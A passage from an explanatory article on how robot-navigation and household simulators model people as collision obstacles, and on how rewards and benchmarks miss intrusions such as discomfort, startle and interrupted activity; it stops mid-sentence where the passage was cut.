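# Simulated People as Collision Obstacles in Robot Navigation and Household Benchmarks

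## Robots, simulated people and what "collision-free" means

Social robot navigation is the study of robots that move through spaces they share with people, such as delivery robots on pavements, supply carts in hospital corridors and assistive robots in homes. Researchers judge a robot by whether it reaches its destination and by how it affects the people around it. Most of their work happens in simulations and laboratories, according to *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of how people and robots meet in transit spaces. Simulations usually represent a person as a moving shape that the robot must not touch.

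A woman stands in a hallway reading a letter. A robot approaches from behind at walking pace and, without changing course, passes one centimetre from her elbow. She jumps and loses her place. A typical simulator would record the same encounter as a perfect run, because the robot reached its destination by the shortest route without touching anyone.

*CostNav* (2025), a benchmark that puts a money value on robot navigation, describes earlier benchmarks as mostly scoring success, path efficiency and collisions. For a successful run, the common efficiency score, success weighted by path length, is the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path the robot took. A robot that takes the shortest path down a ten-metre hallway without hitting anyone therefore gets a perfect score on all three measures. If it adds twenty centimetres to give a person more room, its efficiency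 score drops from 1 to 0.98, even though the run is more considerate.

### Why researchers simulate the people

*Habitat 3.0* (Puig, Undersander and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a home simulator built at Meta, names four obstacles to training robots with real people: safety, scale, cost and the difficulty of setting up a standard test. Safety is the most obvious, because a robot that learns by trial and error will make mistakes around people. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of risks from robots and similar systems, neither ethics nor the law permits systematic tests of situations in which a robot may hurt someone.

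Scale is an almost equally important reason to use simulated people. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a robot to cross a crowd over 10,000 simulated runs, which took about ten hours on one desktop processor. With real volunteers and one minute per run, the same training would take more than four working weeks, and the volunteers would have to return whenever someone changed a setting.

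Simulated tests are also easier to repeat. *Beyond Waypoints* (2026), which presents a simulated benchmark, observes that laboratories struggle to reproduce one another's physical tests because their hardware and surroundings differ. *A Survey* (2025), a review of physical simulators for robot learning, lists lighting, background and sensor noise among the things an experimenter would have to hold steady. Human behaviour is harder to hold steady than lighting. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues, 2025) relays reports of robots that had a good record around their developers but then ran into visitors, probably because the developers had unconsciously learned to keep out of the way. A simulator avoids this problem because it can start every robot from the same positions, with simulated people who have learned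 nothing since the last run.

*Safety in Embodied AI* calls existing simulators a partial solution because safety guarantees from virtual tests often fail once a system leaves the laboratory. The researchers whose discussions Francis and colleagues summarise similarly held that simulation is good for finding problems but does not replace tests with real people.

### Policy, episode, reward and score

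A robot's policy is the rule, learned or programmed, that turns its observations into movements. The policy that Chen and colleagues trained takes in the position, velocity and radius of every person, along with the robot's own goal and preferred speed, and outputs one of 80 moves (five speeds in sixteen directions). An episode is one simulated run, which ends when the robot reaches its goal, fails or runs out of time. In their episodes, the people start on a circle with a radius of four metres and walk to the opposite side, and the robot has to get through them.

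At every step the simulator also computes a number, the reward. Training consists of adjusting the policy until the rewards over an episode add up to as much as possible, with later rewards counting for less. If d is the smallest gap during that step between the robot's edge and anyone else's, in metres, the reward is:

- −0.25 if d is below 0, which means that the two shapes overlap;
- −0.1 + d/2 if d lies between 0 and 0.2;
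- 1 if the robot has reached its goal;
- 0 in every other case.

This reward takes some account of the woman with the letter. The robot loses 0.095 for each step it spends one centimetre from her, compared with the 1 it earns on arrival, and loses nothing at twenty-one centimetres. In one of their two test settings, Chen and colleagues made the robot invisible to the simulated people and removed the penalty for closeness, so a gap of a centimetre earned the same as a gap of a metre. They had a fair reason, since they wanted to test whether the robot could anticipate people's paths without courtesy affecting the result.

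A benchmark is a set of tasks with fixed scoring rules, which lets researchers compare policies. Chen and colleagues tested each policy on 500 random cases. For the invisible robot, they report how often it succeeded, how often it collided, how long it took and its average reward. None of the simulated people in those cases were reading, and the policy has no input for reading, so it would represent a person absorbed in a letter as a disc with zero velocity.

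"Collision" is less precisely defined than a collision rate suggests. Mirsky, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Prevention and Resolution of Conflicts in Social Navigation*, ask whether entering someone's personal space or brushing against a leg counts as one, and conclude that the definition varies between researchers. Their survey starts from conflict, which they define as a situation in which a robot and a pedestrian will collide unless at least one of them changes speed or direction. By that definition, the robot and the reader were never in conflict, because the robot's straight path already missed her.

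### Flat crowds and furnished homes

Chen and colleagues' simulator belongs to a family of crowd simulators in which many walkers cross a flat plan. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares its own simulator with seven others, and one of the newest, ComplexityNav from 2025, still represents pedestrians as paths through two-dimensional geometry. Such a simulator takes little computing power to run and suits questions about traffic, such as whether a robot can find a gap or whether it freezes when the crowd thickens.

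Household simulators model three-dimensional homes with furniture and, often, objects that a robot can pick up, but many contain no people. Puig and colleagues describe the robots and other agents in this line of research as largely "hermits". Habitat 3.0 adds a simulated person and two tasks. In the first, the robot must find the person and follow at a safe distance without interfering. In the second, the robot and the person tidy the house together.

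In both tasks the robot's job involves the person. The woman in the hallway is a bystander, someone near the robot who is neither its user nor its partner in a task. *A Survey on Socially Aware Robot Navigation* (Singamaneni, Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues, 2023) has a category for errands that bring a robot past such people, such as deliveries, and describes the pedestrians in it as "social dynamic obstacles" with whom the robot does not interact. Crowd simulators contain many bystanders, but they only walk, while the person in Habitat 3.0 has things to do, but the robot is there to follow or help. Some simulators combine features of both, such as HabiCrowd (2024), which puts walking crowds into scanned indoor scenes, but neither standard set-up includes a bystander at home who is busy with something of her own.

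Xia and colleagues object to reducing pedestrians to a position and a velocity on a plane. Real people show their intentions through gaze, gesture and the direction their body faces, and a robot cannot learn to read these cues if the simulator leaves them out. Xia and colleagues' simulated pedestrians have 24 moving joints and a walk learned from recordings of human motion. This helps a robot predict where someone will step next, but it gives no information about whether the person minded what the robot did.

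### Eight principles, one contact test

What should a robot do for the people around it, beyond missing them? Francis and colleagues, a group of 31 researchers, define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its own goals while adjusting its behaviour so that it does not make things worse for those around it, and perhaps makes them better. They break this down into eight principles:

1. Safety: the robot does no harm to people, other robots or their surroundings.
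2. Comfort: it causes no annoyance or stress.
3. Legibility: people can tell from its behaviour what it is about to do, such as which side of a hallway it will take.
4. Politeness: it does not cut people off, and it gives a signal such as "excuse me" when it has to squeeze past.
5. Social competency: it follows local conventions, including arbitrary ones like keeping to the left or the right.
6. Understanding other agents: it predicts what people are doing and makes room for it.
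7. Proactivity: it takes the initiative when everyone is stuck, for instance by offering a person the lift first.
8. Contextual appropriateness: it behaves as the setting demands.

The first seven are goals for the robot to pursue alongside its errand, and the eighth determines how much weight each one gets. For example, a robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor may be less polite than one delivering post in the same hospital.

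A contact test measures only part of safety. Francis and colleagues also include damage to the surroundings and robot behaviour that leads people to injure themselves. If someone steps back in alarm and falls down the stairs, the robot has contributed to an injury without touching anyone. Francis and colleagues add that safety has a psychological side, which overlaps with comfort. Comfort is defined by how people react, so a simulator cannot determine it from two shapes and the space between them.

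These principles are a proposal that came out of discussions at a 2022 symposium, and Francis and colleagues say that the field has no agreed definition of social navigation. Singamaneni and colleagues give a shorter list of two minimum requirements: the robot must treat people as special entities whose safety comes first, and its design must minimize disturbance and discomfort. The two groups share several members, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation. A policy that has learned only to avoid contact still fails the second requirement on the shorter list.

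### Four effects that a contact test misses

An intrusion is an unwanted effect on a bystander that involves no contact. The most important intrusions here are entry into personal space, discomfort, startle and interrupted activity, which can occur separately.

Personal space is the area around a person in which another's presence feels too close. A robot enters it, for example, by waiting for a lift just behind someone. A simulator already tracks where the robot and the person are at every step, so it needs little more than a distance threshold to detect this, but the threshold is hard to choose. Francis and colleagues give the example of an "intimate" distance of 0.45 metres and a "personal" one of 1.2 metres, following the tradition of the anthropologist Edward Hall, and reduce both distances once the robot and the person are inside the lift. *Walking with Robots* argues that no one distance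 is right, because preferences vary with the situation, culture and personality. A careful simulator would therefore have to represent the setting and something about the person, as well as the distance between person and robot.

Discomfort is annoyance or stress, and a robot can cause it without being close. A hospital cart that surges and brakes as it follows a patient on crutches down a corridor could cause discomfort even if it always stays two metres back. Francis and colleagues name speed, jittery motion and unexpected head movements among the causes. A robot can also enter someone's personal space without causing discomfort. If the woman in the hallway had been absorbed enough in her letter, she might never have noticed the robot. A simulator can easily log the robot's speed and jitter, but to predict discomfort it would need a model of how people react to them. Francis and colleagues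 report that many researchers think no existing model is good enough for this, and the alternative is to ask people.

A quiet robot coming round a blind corner can startle a man carrying coffee, making him spill it over his hand. Restaurant staff call out "corner" to prevent this, and Francis and colleagues suggest that robots could do the same. To register a startle, a simulator would have to represent what the person can see and hear, where their attention is, and when they first notice the robot. Chen and colleagues' simulated crowd has no such moment, because everyone can observe the robot's position and speed either from the start or never, depending on the setting. HuNavSim, a pedestrian simulator that Francis and colleagues review, comes closer, with people who behave in a "surprised" or "fearful" way. But these behaviours are programmed into the pedestrians, and they change a robot's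 score only if someone also writes a measure that counts the surprise.

A robot interrupts an activity when it makes a person stop, wait or start again. It might halt between a sofa and a television, too far from the viewer to crowd them, or drive between two people who are talking. To model interruptions, a simulator has to represent what the person is doing, which object or other person is involved, how much floor space the activity needs, and what would interrupt it. It also needs a way to tell bad interruptions from good ones, because Francis and colleagues, in discussing proactivity, allow that interrupting someone is sometimes the more social choice.

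Walkers in a crowd simulator have only a destination, so a robot can delay them or push them off course but cannot interrupt a conversation. The simulated person in Habitat 3.0 can also pick things up and put them down, so a robot can get in the way of a chore. Puig and colleagues report that trained robots learned to back away and let the person through. The simulated person cannot read a letter. A designer could easily add a reading pose, but the robot's score would stay the same unless the simulator also tracked whether the reader had lost her place.

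## How simulators build a person: body, contact test and movement

A designer adding a person to a simulator has to choose a body, which determines what the simulator counts as contact, and a movement rule, which determines where the person goes next and whether the robot can influence that.

### From discs to skeletons

In most crowd simulators, the body is a disc on a flat floor. The robot is a disc too, and the two touch when the distance between their centres is smaller than the sum of their radii:

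√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²) < r₁ + r₂

If the robot's radius is 0.35 metres and the person's is 0.25, they are in contact when their centres are less than 0.60 metres apart. Subtracting both radii from the distance between the centres gives the gap between their surfaces, which is d in Chen and colleagues' reward.

This test takes very little computation, but the disc leaves out the person's arms. Suppose the woman reading in the hallway has a disc with a radius of 0.25 metres, and her elbow sticks out 0.35 metres from the middle of her body. A robot whose edge passes 0.26 metres from her middle would hit her elbow, and the simulator would record no contact. A radius of 0.35 metres would cover the elbow, but it would also count the empty air in front of her chest and behind her back as part of her body, so the robot would have to stay out of gaps it could safely use.

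A capsule is a more flexible shape, formed by thickening a straight line segment equally in every direction, like a sausage. Two capsules touch when the shortest distance between their segments is less than the sum of their radii, which is the disc test with lines instead of points. On a level floor, one upright capsule is no better than a disc because the two look the same from above. Capsules are an improvement when a simulator uses several, such as one for each forearm and thigh. Some robots also need more than one shape. Puig and colleagues represent Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, with one cylinder at the centre and another at the front because its long body does not fit into a single cylinder.

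Household simulators need figures that look like people because their robots often navigate by camera. According to Puig and colleagues, the human figures in iGibson 2.0, an earlier home simulator, were rigid bodies that moved along preset tracks in a navigation task. Such a figure can block a doorway, but it cannot bend an arm or leave its track.

The person in Habitat 3.0 has a skeleton of bones with rotating joints, and a skin, which is a surface mesh that follows the skeleton. The simulator uses the skeleton for poses and collision tests. The skin makes the person look realistic in the robot's camera images but has no effect on the physics. If part of the skin lies outside the collision shape around the bones, the robot can pass through that part without the simulator recording a contact.

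The bodies come from SMPL-X, a statistical model that describes a person's pose with 109 numbers and their build with ten. Puig and colleagues prepare twelve bodies in advance (four male, four female and four neutral), which saves computation but makes the skin deform less realistically as the body bends. The pose includes joints in the face, but the simulated person only walks and moves objects, and neither skill requires facial movement.

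### Why speed matters

Most of these simplifications save time. Puig and colleagues' robot needed about 200 million simulated steps to learn to find and follow a person, which took four days on four graphics processors. One copy of their simulator, with one robot and one person, runs at about 136 frames a second. Sixteen copies on a single processor together reach about 1,190 frames a second, or 1,345 if a second robot replaces the person. At one frame per step, simulating 200 million steps with a person would take seventeen days with one copy and about two days with sixteen, excluding the learning itself. Puig and colleagues say earlier simulators with human figures run at roughly a tenth of the speed of theirs, so the two-day simulation would take almost three weeks.

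Removing the skin hardly changes the frame rate. The joints slow the simulation more. A person alone runs at 188 frames a second and a robot alone at 245. The need for speed is therefore a good explanation for why simulated people have simple bodies, but a poor one for why they lack attention or annoyance. A variable for how annoyed someone is would add a few sums per step, far fewer than a set of joints. The obstacle to adding these states is the lack of a trusted model of discomfort.

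### Walking the shortest path

In Habitat 3.0's find-and-follow task, the person walks like this:

1. The simulator picks random points in the home for the person to visit.
2. A path planner finds the shortest route to the next point that avoids walls and furniture, and divides it into waypoints.
3. The person turns on the spot, as one rigid piece, to face the first waypoint.
4. She moves straight ahead while the simulator repeats a recording of one walking cycle, a step with each foot.
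5. At the waypoint she turns again, and so on until she arrives.

The simulated person does not respond to the robot. Puig and colleagues fix her route in advance so that every policy faces the same test. If the robot stands in a doorway on that route, she walks into it and the episode ends. About half of their test episodes ended this way. Because she never steps aside, only the robot can avoid a collision, and some trained robots learned to back away to let her through.

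To let the person handle objects, Puig and colleagues calculate in advance, for each body, a set of poses with the feet in place and one hand at different points around the body. To reach for a cup, the simulator blends the nearest stored poses, then attaches the cup to the hand when the hand reaches it. In the tidying task, a planner or a learned policy chooses which object the person fetches. Some of these policies were trained together with the robot's policy, so the two could learn to divide the work. The person can therefore respond to the robot by choosing a different chore, but she has no way to show that it is bothering her.

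### ORCA: choosing a permitted velocity

Simulated walkers need some way to avoid one another, and a popular one is optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA. Each walker repeats the following calculation at every step:

1. For each neighbour, find all the relative velocities that would make the two discs touch within a set time, such as four seconds.
2. If the current relative velocity is among them, find the smallest change that would avoid the contact.
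3. Take responsibility for half of that change, and rule out every velocity of one's own that would contribute less than this half.
4. From the velocities that remain permitted for all neighbours, choose the one closest to the velocity one would like, which points towards the goal at a comfortable speed.

Suppose two people, each with a radius of 0.3 metres, are four metres apart and walking straight at each other at one metre per second. To miss each other, they have to change their relative velocity, which is two metres per second, by at least 0.30 metres per second, almost entirely sideways. Each person makes half of that change, a small and natural-looking adjustment of 0.15 metres per second.

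The rule makes the smallest change in velocity that prevents an overlap, so the two discs pass with a surface gap of zero. It treats every velocity outside the forbidden set as equally safe, however close the pass. A designer who wants people to keep more distance has to add a margin to the radius, and the rule then treats the larger disc exactly as it treated the smaller one.

A person who moves by ORCA responds to a robot if the designer includes the robot among the person's neighbours, but only by changing speed or direction. As Biswas, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *SocNavBench*, ORCA guarantees no collisions only if everyone follows the same rule. This condition fails when, for example, a real pedestrian is looking at a phone and does not do half of the avoiding.

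### Social forces

The social force model also makes walkers respond to one another, but through a push that grows as they get closer. The physicists Helbing and Molnár proposed it in 1995 in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*. A social force measures a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. The person moves as if something were pushing them, though the force is not physical.

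One force pulls each walker towards their goal:

goal force = (desired velocity − actual velocity) / τ

Helbing and Molnár set τ, the time a walker takes to get back to their preferred speed, at 0.5 seconds. Their walkers' preferred speeds average 1.34 metres per second. If something stops a walker who prefers that speed, the goal force is 1.34 / 0.5, or about 2.7 metres per second squared.

Other people repel the walker. Helbing and Molnár reason that people feel more uncomfortable the closer they get to a stranger, who may turn out to be aggressive. They describe this with a potential, which is like the height of a hill around the other person:

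V(b) = V₀ · e^(−b/σ), with V₀ = 2.1 m²/s² and σ = 0.3 m

The repulsive force is the steepness of the hill. If the other body is standing still, b is the distance r between the two centres, and the force is 7 · e^(−r/0.3) metres per second squared. That is about 0.01 at two metres, 0.25 at one metre and 1.3 at half a metre, so a walker would barely react to a robot parked two metres away but would swerve noticeably at half a metre.

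If the other body is moving, the hill stretches out in front of it:

2b = √((|r| + |r − v·Δt·e|)² − (v·Δt)²)

In this formula, r is the vector from the other body to the walker, v is the other body's speed, e is its direction of travel and Δt is two seconds. For a robot moving at one metre per second, b is 0 for a walker one metre directly ahead of it and 1.73 for a walker one metre directly behind. Walkers therefore move out of the way of an approaching body and mostly ignore it once it has passed.

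The model changes each walker's velocity according to the sum of the forces from their goal, other people, walls and any attractions, such as friends or shop windows. It also includes a term for random variation, but Helbing and Molnár left both this term and the attractions out of their published simulations.

Helbing and Molnár's original walkers have no physical width. A walker heading straight for a parked robot, with no sideways push, would stop where the repulsion balances the goal force of 2.7. The two centres would then be 0.29 metres apart, so the walker's centre would be inside a robot with a radius of 0.35 metres. Helbing and Molnár acknowledge that a hard core would be more realistic, but found that it made no difference in their simulations because the walkers kept far enough apart.

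Later versions account for people's size. *Investigation of Pedestrian Dynamics in Circle Antipode Experiments* (2018) includes the radii of both pedestrians in the repulsion. *Quantitative Comparison Between Crowd Models for Evacuation Planning and Evaluation* (2014) uses a version in which the repulsion is 2,000 newtons at contact and decays exponentially with a length scale of eight centimetres. The force drops to about 164 newtons at a surface gap of twenty centimetres and 4 newtons at fifty. Once bodies touch, the model adds forces for squeezing and friction. These settings suit a crowd pressing towards an exit, but with them a simulated bystander at home would let others come very close before moving away.

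The evidence for the original model is mainly about crowds. Helbing and Molnár's simulated walkers formed lanes when they met people coming the other way, about four on a walkway ten metres wide. When two groups met at a narrow door, one group got through for a while and then the other. Observers have seen both patterns in real crowds. This match supports the model as a description of how pedestrian traffic flows, but the simulations included no robots, so it does not show how an individual responds to one.

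The person again responds only by changing velocity. Discomfort was part of the argument for the repulsive force, but the model represents it only through the movement it causes. Some benchmarks do later add up the forces as a measure of comfort.

### Replaying real pedestrians

Biswas and colleagues object to testing robots against either kind of formula, because a robot that does well among ORCA walkers may only be suited to ORCA. Each of their simulated people instead repeats the path and speed of a real pedestrian recorded in one of two widely used collections, UCY and ETH. Their benchmark has 33 episodes of up to a minute, each with 24 to 72 people who walk in groups, follow one another, pace about and wait.

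No robot was present when these people walked, so they cannot respond to the simulated one. If the robot drives into someone, the simulator counts a collision and the person continues along the recorded path. Biswas and colleagues defend this by assuming that the recorded path is the one the person preferred, and that a considerate robot should at least not force anyone off it. On this view, a robot that comes very close to a recorded path has probably done something wrong even without a collision, because a real person would have moved out of its way.

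This is a reasonable standard for a robot that should stay out of people's way, and it avoids guessing how people react. But it also removes ordinary cooperation. Two people who meet in a corridor usually both move over a little, and a robot that expects this would do badly among recorded people, who don't move aside for it. *HuNavSim* (Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues, 2023) criticises replay because it ignores the robot's effect on where people walk.

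The results show how much the lack of cooperation can matter. Biswas and colleagues set ORCA to do all of the avoiding instead of half, and a robot that used it still hit pedestrians in eight of the 33 episodes. A robot steered by social forces succeeded in 32 episodes, and one with no awareness of pedestrians succeeded in nine. ORCA's guarantee did not apply because the recorded people were not following any rule that the robot shared, so the result does not show that ORCA is worse around people who give way.

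A recording also shows what someone did but not why. A person who stops for ten seconds may be waiting for a friend, reading a sign or feeling unwell. A robot could pass behind each of them at the same distance and get the same score. The benchmark can give the recorded people realistic bodies, using 6,000 human models that vary in build, pose and walking speed, but these add no information about what the person was thinking.

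### What these people lack

Shortest-path walking, ORCA, social forces and replay all represent a person mainly by position and movement. This is enough to produce foot traffic but omits several internal states that matter for intrusion.

Of the missing attributes, attention comes closest to being modelled. Helbing and Molnár give each walker a 200-degree field of view and halve the influence of anything outside it. However, a woman watching the robot and a woman staring at a letter get the same value if they face the same way. The model also lets people react to things they cannot notice. If a designer set the reader's desired speed to zero and a robot stopped half a metre behind her, she would drift forward, still reading.

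The simulated people cannot hear. The half-strength influence from behind could represent the sound of footsteps, but it would be the same for a silent robot and a rattling cart. This matters in homes and hospitals, where people often hear a robot before they see it and the noise itself can be a nuisance.

These models don't simulate surprised reactions, such as gasping, freezing or spilling a drink, because they have no moment when a person notices the robot. Social forces grow smoothly as the robot approaches, and ORCA uses a neighbour's exact velocity as soon as it takes that neighbour into account.

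Simulated people also have no task that a robot could set back. If a robot delays a walker in a simulated crowd by three seconds, the only effect is that he arrives three seconds later. A real person counting tablets into a pill box may have to start again after a one-second interruption. In Habitat 3.0, a simulated person carrying a cup doesn't drop it, however suddenly the robot appears.

Finally, the social force model doesn't account for lasting annoyance. Repulsion depends only on where everyone is and how they are moving now, so a man reacts to a robot cutting in front of him the seventh time as he did the first. Helbing and Molnár do include change over time elsewhere, since a walker's interest in a shop window fades as he looks at it. A similar term could make irritation build up and fade, but the designer would need to know how quickly this happens in real people.

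### People with a scripted reaction to the robot

Some simulators go further. HuNavSim, which Pérez-Higueras and colleagues built on the social force model, gives each simulated person one of six reactions to a robot:

- Regular: the person treats the robot as another pedestrian.
- Impassive: the person treats it as an obstacle, like a piece of furniture.
- Surprised: on seeing the robot, the person stops walking and turns to look at it.
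- Curious: the person leaves their route and slowly approaches the robot, then loses interest after thirty seconds.
- Scared: the person keeps well away, because the simulator adds an extra repulsive force and lowers their top speed.
- Threatening: the person walks in front of the robot to block it, and gets bored after forty seconds.

These simulated people can swerve, stop, stare at the robot, follow it or obstruct it. They change what they are doing when they see the robot, and a behaviour tree (a branching set of conditions and actions) controls how they switch between activities.

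In HuNavSim, the designer assigns each person's reaction to the robot in advance. A "surprised" person stops whether the robot has been in plain view across a large room or suddenly comes out from behind a door, while a "regular" person is not startled in either case. Surprise is therefore more like a personality trait than an effect of what the robot did, so a robot cannot learn from it how to avoid startling people.

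When a scripted person walks up to the robot, the scoring can count this as an intrusion by the robot. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues tested three navigation methods in a room with one regular, one curious and one threatening person. With all three methods, the robot spent no time in the "intimate" space of the regular or the curious person. It spent 45 to 58 per cent of the time in the threatening person's intimate space, because that person had walked up to it. The highest figure came from the most socially aware method, which often slowed the robot almost to a halt to avoid trouble.

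In simpler tests, where regular pedestrians crossed the robot's path, each of the three methods completed its ten runs without a collision, so the contact test did not distinguish them. The closest approach was 0.23 metres for the method with no social rules, 0.21 for the one that adds a penalty to the area around people, and 0.49 for the one that predicts social forces. The added penalty did not help because several people came close at once and every way out was heavily penalised, so the robot headed for its goal anyway.

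*HuNavSim 2.0* (Escudero-Jiménez, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, 2025) adds a much larger set of actions. In the paper's example, a warehouse worker inspects goods, notices the robot, walks over to look at it and returns to his round. Later he sees a colleague, checks that the colleague is looking back, and starts a conversation. The people also vary more in how they walk, because the simulator can draw the strengths of their social forces at random from a realistic range.

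This gives simulated people something that looks like attention, and activities that a robot could disturb. The worker shows interest in the robot because the script includes a step for that. A designer could also write a rule that ends a conversation when the robot drives through it. But the worker's inspection consists of walking to a place, looking at a point and waiting for a timer, so he isn't keeping a count that an interruption could make him lose.

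HuNavSim 2.0 also adds four measures of "danger and surprise", taken from earlier work by Singamaneni and colleagues, to the 28 measures in the original version. The new measures improve on counting collisions, but a surprise measure is useful only to the extent that it reflects what startles real people, and a simulation cannot test that.

Arena 4.0, a system for training and testing robots, uses the original HuNavSim to control its pedestrians, according to Escudero-Jiménez and colleagues. Robots in Arena 4.0 therefore encounter the same six reactions, with the same limitation that a person's type is fixed in advance.

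### Many kinds of pedestrian, one kind of body

A robot that looks considerate among one group of people may not among another if the groups respond to robots differently. *PopNavShift* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this by repeating the same encounters with different simulated populations.

The process starts with 600 invented personal profiles, with details such as patience, time pressure, mobility and trust in technology. A language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, processes each profile and answers questions about eight encounters with a robot. For each encounter, it chooses whether the person would continue, slow down, stop, yield, pass or take a detour. It also rates preferences such as how much space the person wants. A fixed formula converts the answers into seven settings for a simulated pedestrian: preferred speed, distance from robots, strength of avoidance, willingness to yield,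 reaction delay, the distance at which a detour begins, and readiness to use small gaps.

Pedestrians' preferred speeds range from 0.6 to 1.8 metres per second, their distances from the robot from 0.3 to 1.2 metres, and their reaction delays from 0.15 to 1.2 seconds. When a robot comes within range, the pedestrian waits out the reaction delay, then checks whether the two are about to come too close. If so, the pedestrian may slow down or aim for a point to one side. ORCA then computes the actual steps.

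Tan and colleagues built 312 encounters on pavements, at crossings, in bottlenecks and around obstacles. They ran each one with every combination of eight populations and three robot controllers, for a total of 7,488 runs. They also ran each encounter without a robot for every population. A simple measure of the burden on a pedestrian is then how much longer the walk takes with the robot than without it.

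The reactive controller adjusts only when a conflict is close. The early-yielding controller moves aside to let people pass. The third controller uses ORCA, which assumes that both sides will adjust their motion to avoid a collision.

| | Reactive | Early yielding | ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs completed successfully | 90.3% | 81.5% | 87.8% |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 2.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
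| Average delay per pedestrian | 1.25 s | 1.06 s | 0.65 s |
| Average delay for the worst-affected tenth | 5.13 s | 4.42 s | 2.80 s |

The controller designed to give way had the most collisions with pedestrians, and the one that finished most often delayed them the most. The ORCA robot did best for pedestrians but ran into walls or other fixed objects in 7.1 per cent of runs. The worst-affected tenth of pedestrians lost about four times as much time as the average pedestrian.

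In the main experiment, Tan and colleagues took 202 profiles of people who were in little or no hurry, added only a deadline, and asked the language model the same questions again. They then checked how often two controllers swapped places in the ranking. The order reversed in 8.6 per cent of comparisons when they ranked the controllers by the robot's travel time, 22.4 per cent when they used average pedestrian delay, and 23.9 per cent when they used the delay of the worst-affected tenth. The deadline reduced delays around the reactive and ORCA robots but increased them around the robot that yields early.

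So the results of a benchmark with one fixed population can be fairly stable on which robot is fastest, but much less stable on which robot delays people least. Across all 28 pairs of populations, 8.7 per cent of comparisons reversed for robot travel time and 25.8 per cent for average pedestrian delay. The pattern also held when Tan and colleagues left out encounters that some controllers had failed to complete, and when they replaced ORCA with another model of pedestrian movement.

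The size of the effect is much less certain. In a smaller set of encounters that all three controllers completed, average-delay rankings reversed in 10.5 per cent of comparisons with ORCA pedestrians and 35.2 per cent with the other model. The populations are also a language model's guesses about invented people. Tan and colleagues did not check these guesses against real people who had described themselves and met a robot, and they warn against reading the results as the effect of deadlines on actual pedestrians.

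These pedestrians vary, but they are all still discs. Tan and colleagues list this among the study's limitations, along with the absence of groups and of the shapes of wheelchairs and walking aids. A profile that mentions a mobility problem produces a slower disc, but not one that needs a wider gap to turn a wheelchair. The reaction delay is the closest the simulation comes to modelling attention, but it depends on the person's urgency and trust in robots, not on whether they are reading a letter. Delay is a useful measure of intrusion because it needs no contact, but five seconds of waiting counts the same for someone out for a stroll as for someone carrying a pan of hot soup.

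## What rewards and benchmark scores count

Delaying a person, interrupting a conversation or bumping someone's elbow affects a robot's policy only if the reward includes it. The benchmark that later ranks the policy often measures different things.

### What a close pass costs

Chen and colleagues' crowd-navigation reward does penalise closeness. It subtracts 0.05 for a step with a gap of ten centimetres between the surfaces of the robot and a simulated person, and gives 1 for reaching the goal. But with their discount factor of 0.9 and a preferred robot speed of one metre per second, a reward loses a tenth of its value for every second the robot takes to get it.

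Arriving after eleven seconds is therefore worth 0.9¹¹, or 0.314, and arriving after ten is worth 0.349, so arriving a second earlier gains 0.035. If the robot could save that second by squeezing past someone five seconds into the run, with a single step at a gap of ten centimetres, the penalty would be 0.05 × 0.9⁵, or 0.030, slightly less than the gain. With two such steps, the penalty would exceed the gain. A robot that learns from this reward should accept a close pass that is brief and saves enough time.

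Chen and colleagues also report what they call the discomfort frequency, the share of a run during which the gap to the nearest person is below 0.2 metres. These are some of their results for a robot that the simulated people can see:

| Policy | Runs with a collision | Time closer than 0.2 m | Time to goal | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA with an added margin | 0% | 0% | 12.29 s | 0.284 |
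| CADRL, an earlier learned policy | 3% | 10% | 10.82 s | 0.291 |
| LSTM-RL, another learned policy | 2% | 5% | 11.29 s | 0.299 |
| Chen and colleagues' full model | 0% | 3% | 10.59 s | 0.334 |

The ORCA robot kept its distance throughout because Chen and colleagues added 0.1 metres to its radius and everyone in the crowd followed the same rule. It also got the lowest reward. CADRL hit someone in 3 per cent of runs and spent a tenth of its time too close to people, yet it scored slightly higher because it arrived a second and a half sooner. The difference of 0.007 is too small to prove much about the two policies, but if the reward had penalised closeness heavily, the ORCA robot would have easily outscored CADRL.

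Chen and colleagues attribute ORCA's low reward to short-sighted and conservative movement. That criticism is fair for its travel time, but part of being conservative here was staying out of people's way. Moving quickly and keeping a distance from people need not conflict much, since their own model was faster than CADRL and spent less than a third as much time too close to people.

### When closeness is the goal

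Habitat 3.0's find-and-follow task gives the robot credit for staying between one and two metres from the person. A robot that follows someone from the kitchen to the bathroom door at a distance of 1.5 metres does what the task requires.

The lower limit of one metre rewards the robot for keeping some distance, so this score accounts for the person more than a contact test alone does. However, the measure of following gives no credit at any distance outside the band, so half a metre and five metres score the same, though only the first is likely to bother anyone. The band also describes the distance a companion would keep, so learning to stay inside it does not teach a policy when to leave someone alone.

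Puig and colleagues' hand-written controller ended 52 per cent of its episodes in a collision, and their learned policy 51 per cent. Because the simulated person never gives way, these rates reflect both the robot's mistakes and the difficulty of leaving a narrow doorway in time. They do not measure how either robot would affect someone who could step aside or who would prefer not to have a robot behind her.

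### Adding several measures together

Other navigation tasks give the robot a destination and treat people as obstacles. *SocialNav-Map* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents a controller for such a task that needs no training in the building where it will work. The controller draws a floor map from the robot's depth camera and marks each person on it as an occupied disc with a radius of 0.25 metres. It then predicts where each person will go from their recent movement and the direction they face, and marks those places as occupied too. These marks expire after five time steps so that old predictions don't block the robot's way.

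The prediction from facing direction extends a line ahead of the person whether or not they are walking, which has a considerate side effect. If someone stood facing a television, the published formula would mark some of the floor between them and the screen as occupied, and the robot would tend to go behind them. The controller has no information about televisions, so it would do the same for someone facing a blank wall.

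Zhang and colleagues count a run as successful if the robot stops within about 0.2 metres of its goal, in at most 500 steps, without coming closer than about 0.1 metres to anyone. They introduce social navigation as respecting social norms and ensuring people's comfort, but a robot can meet this criterion while passing 11 centimetres from every person.

A benchmark can make up for a lax success criterion by adding other measures to it. Suppose the total score is:

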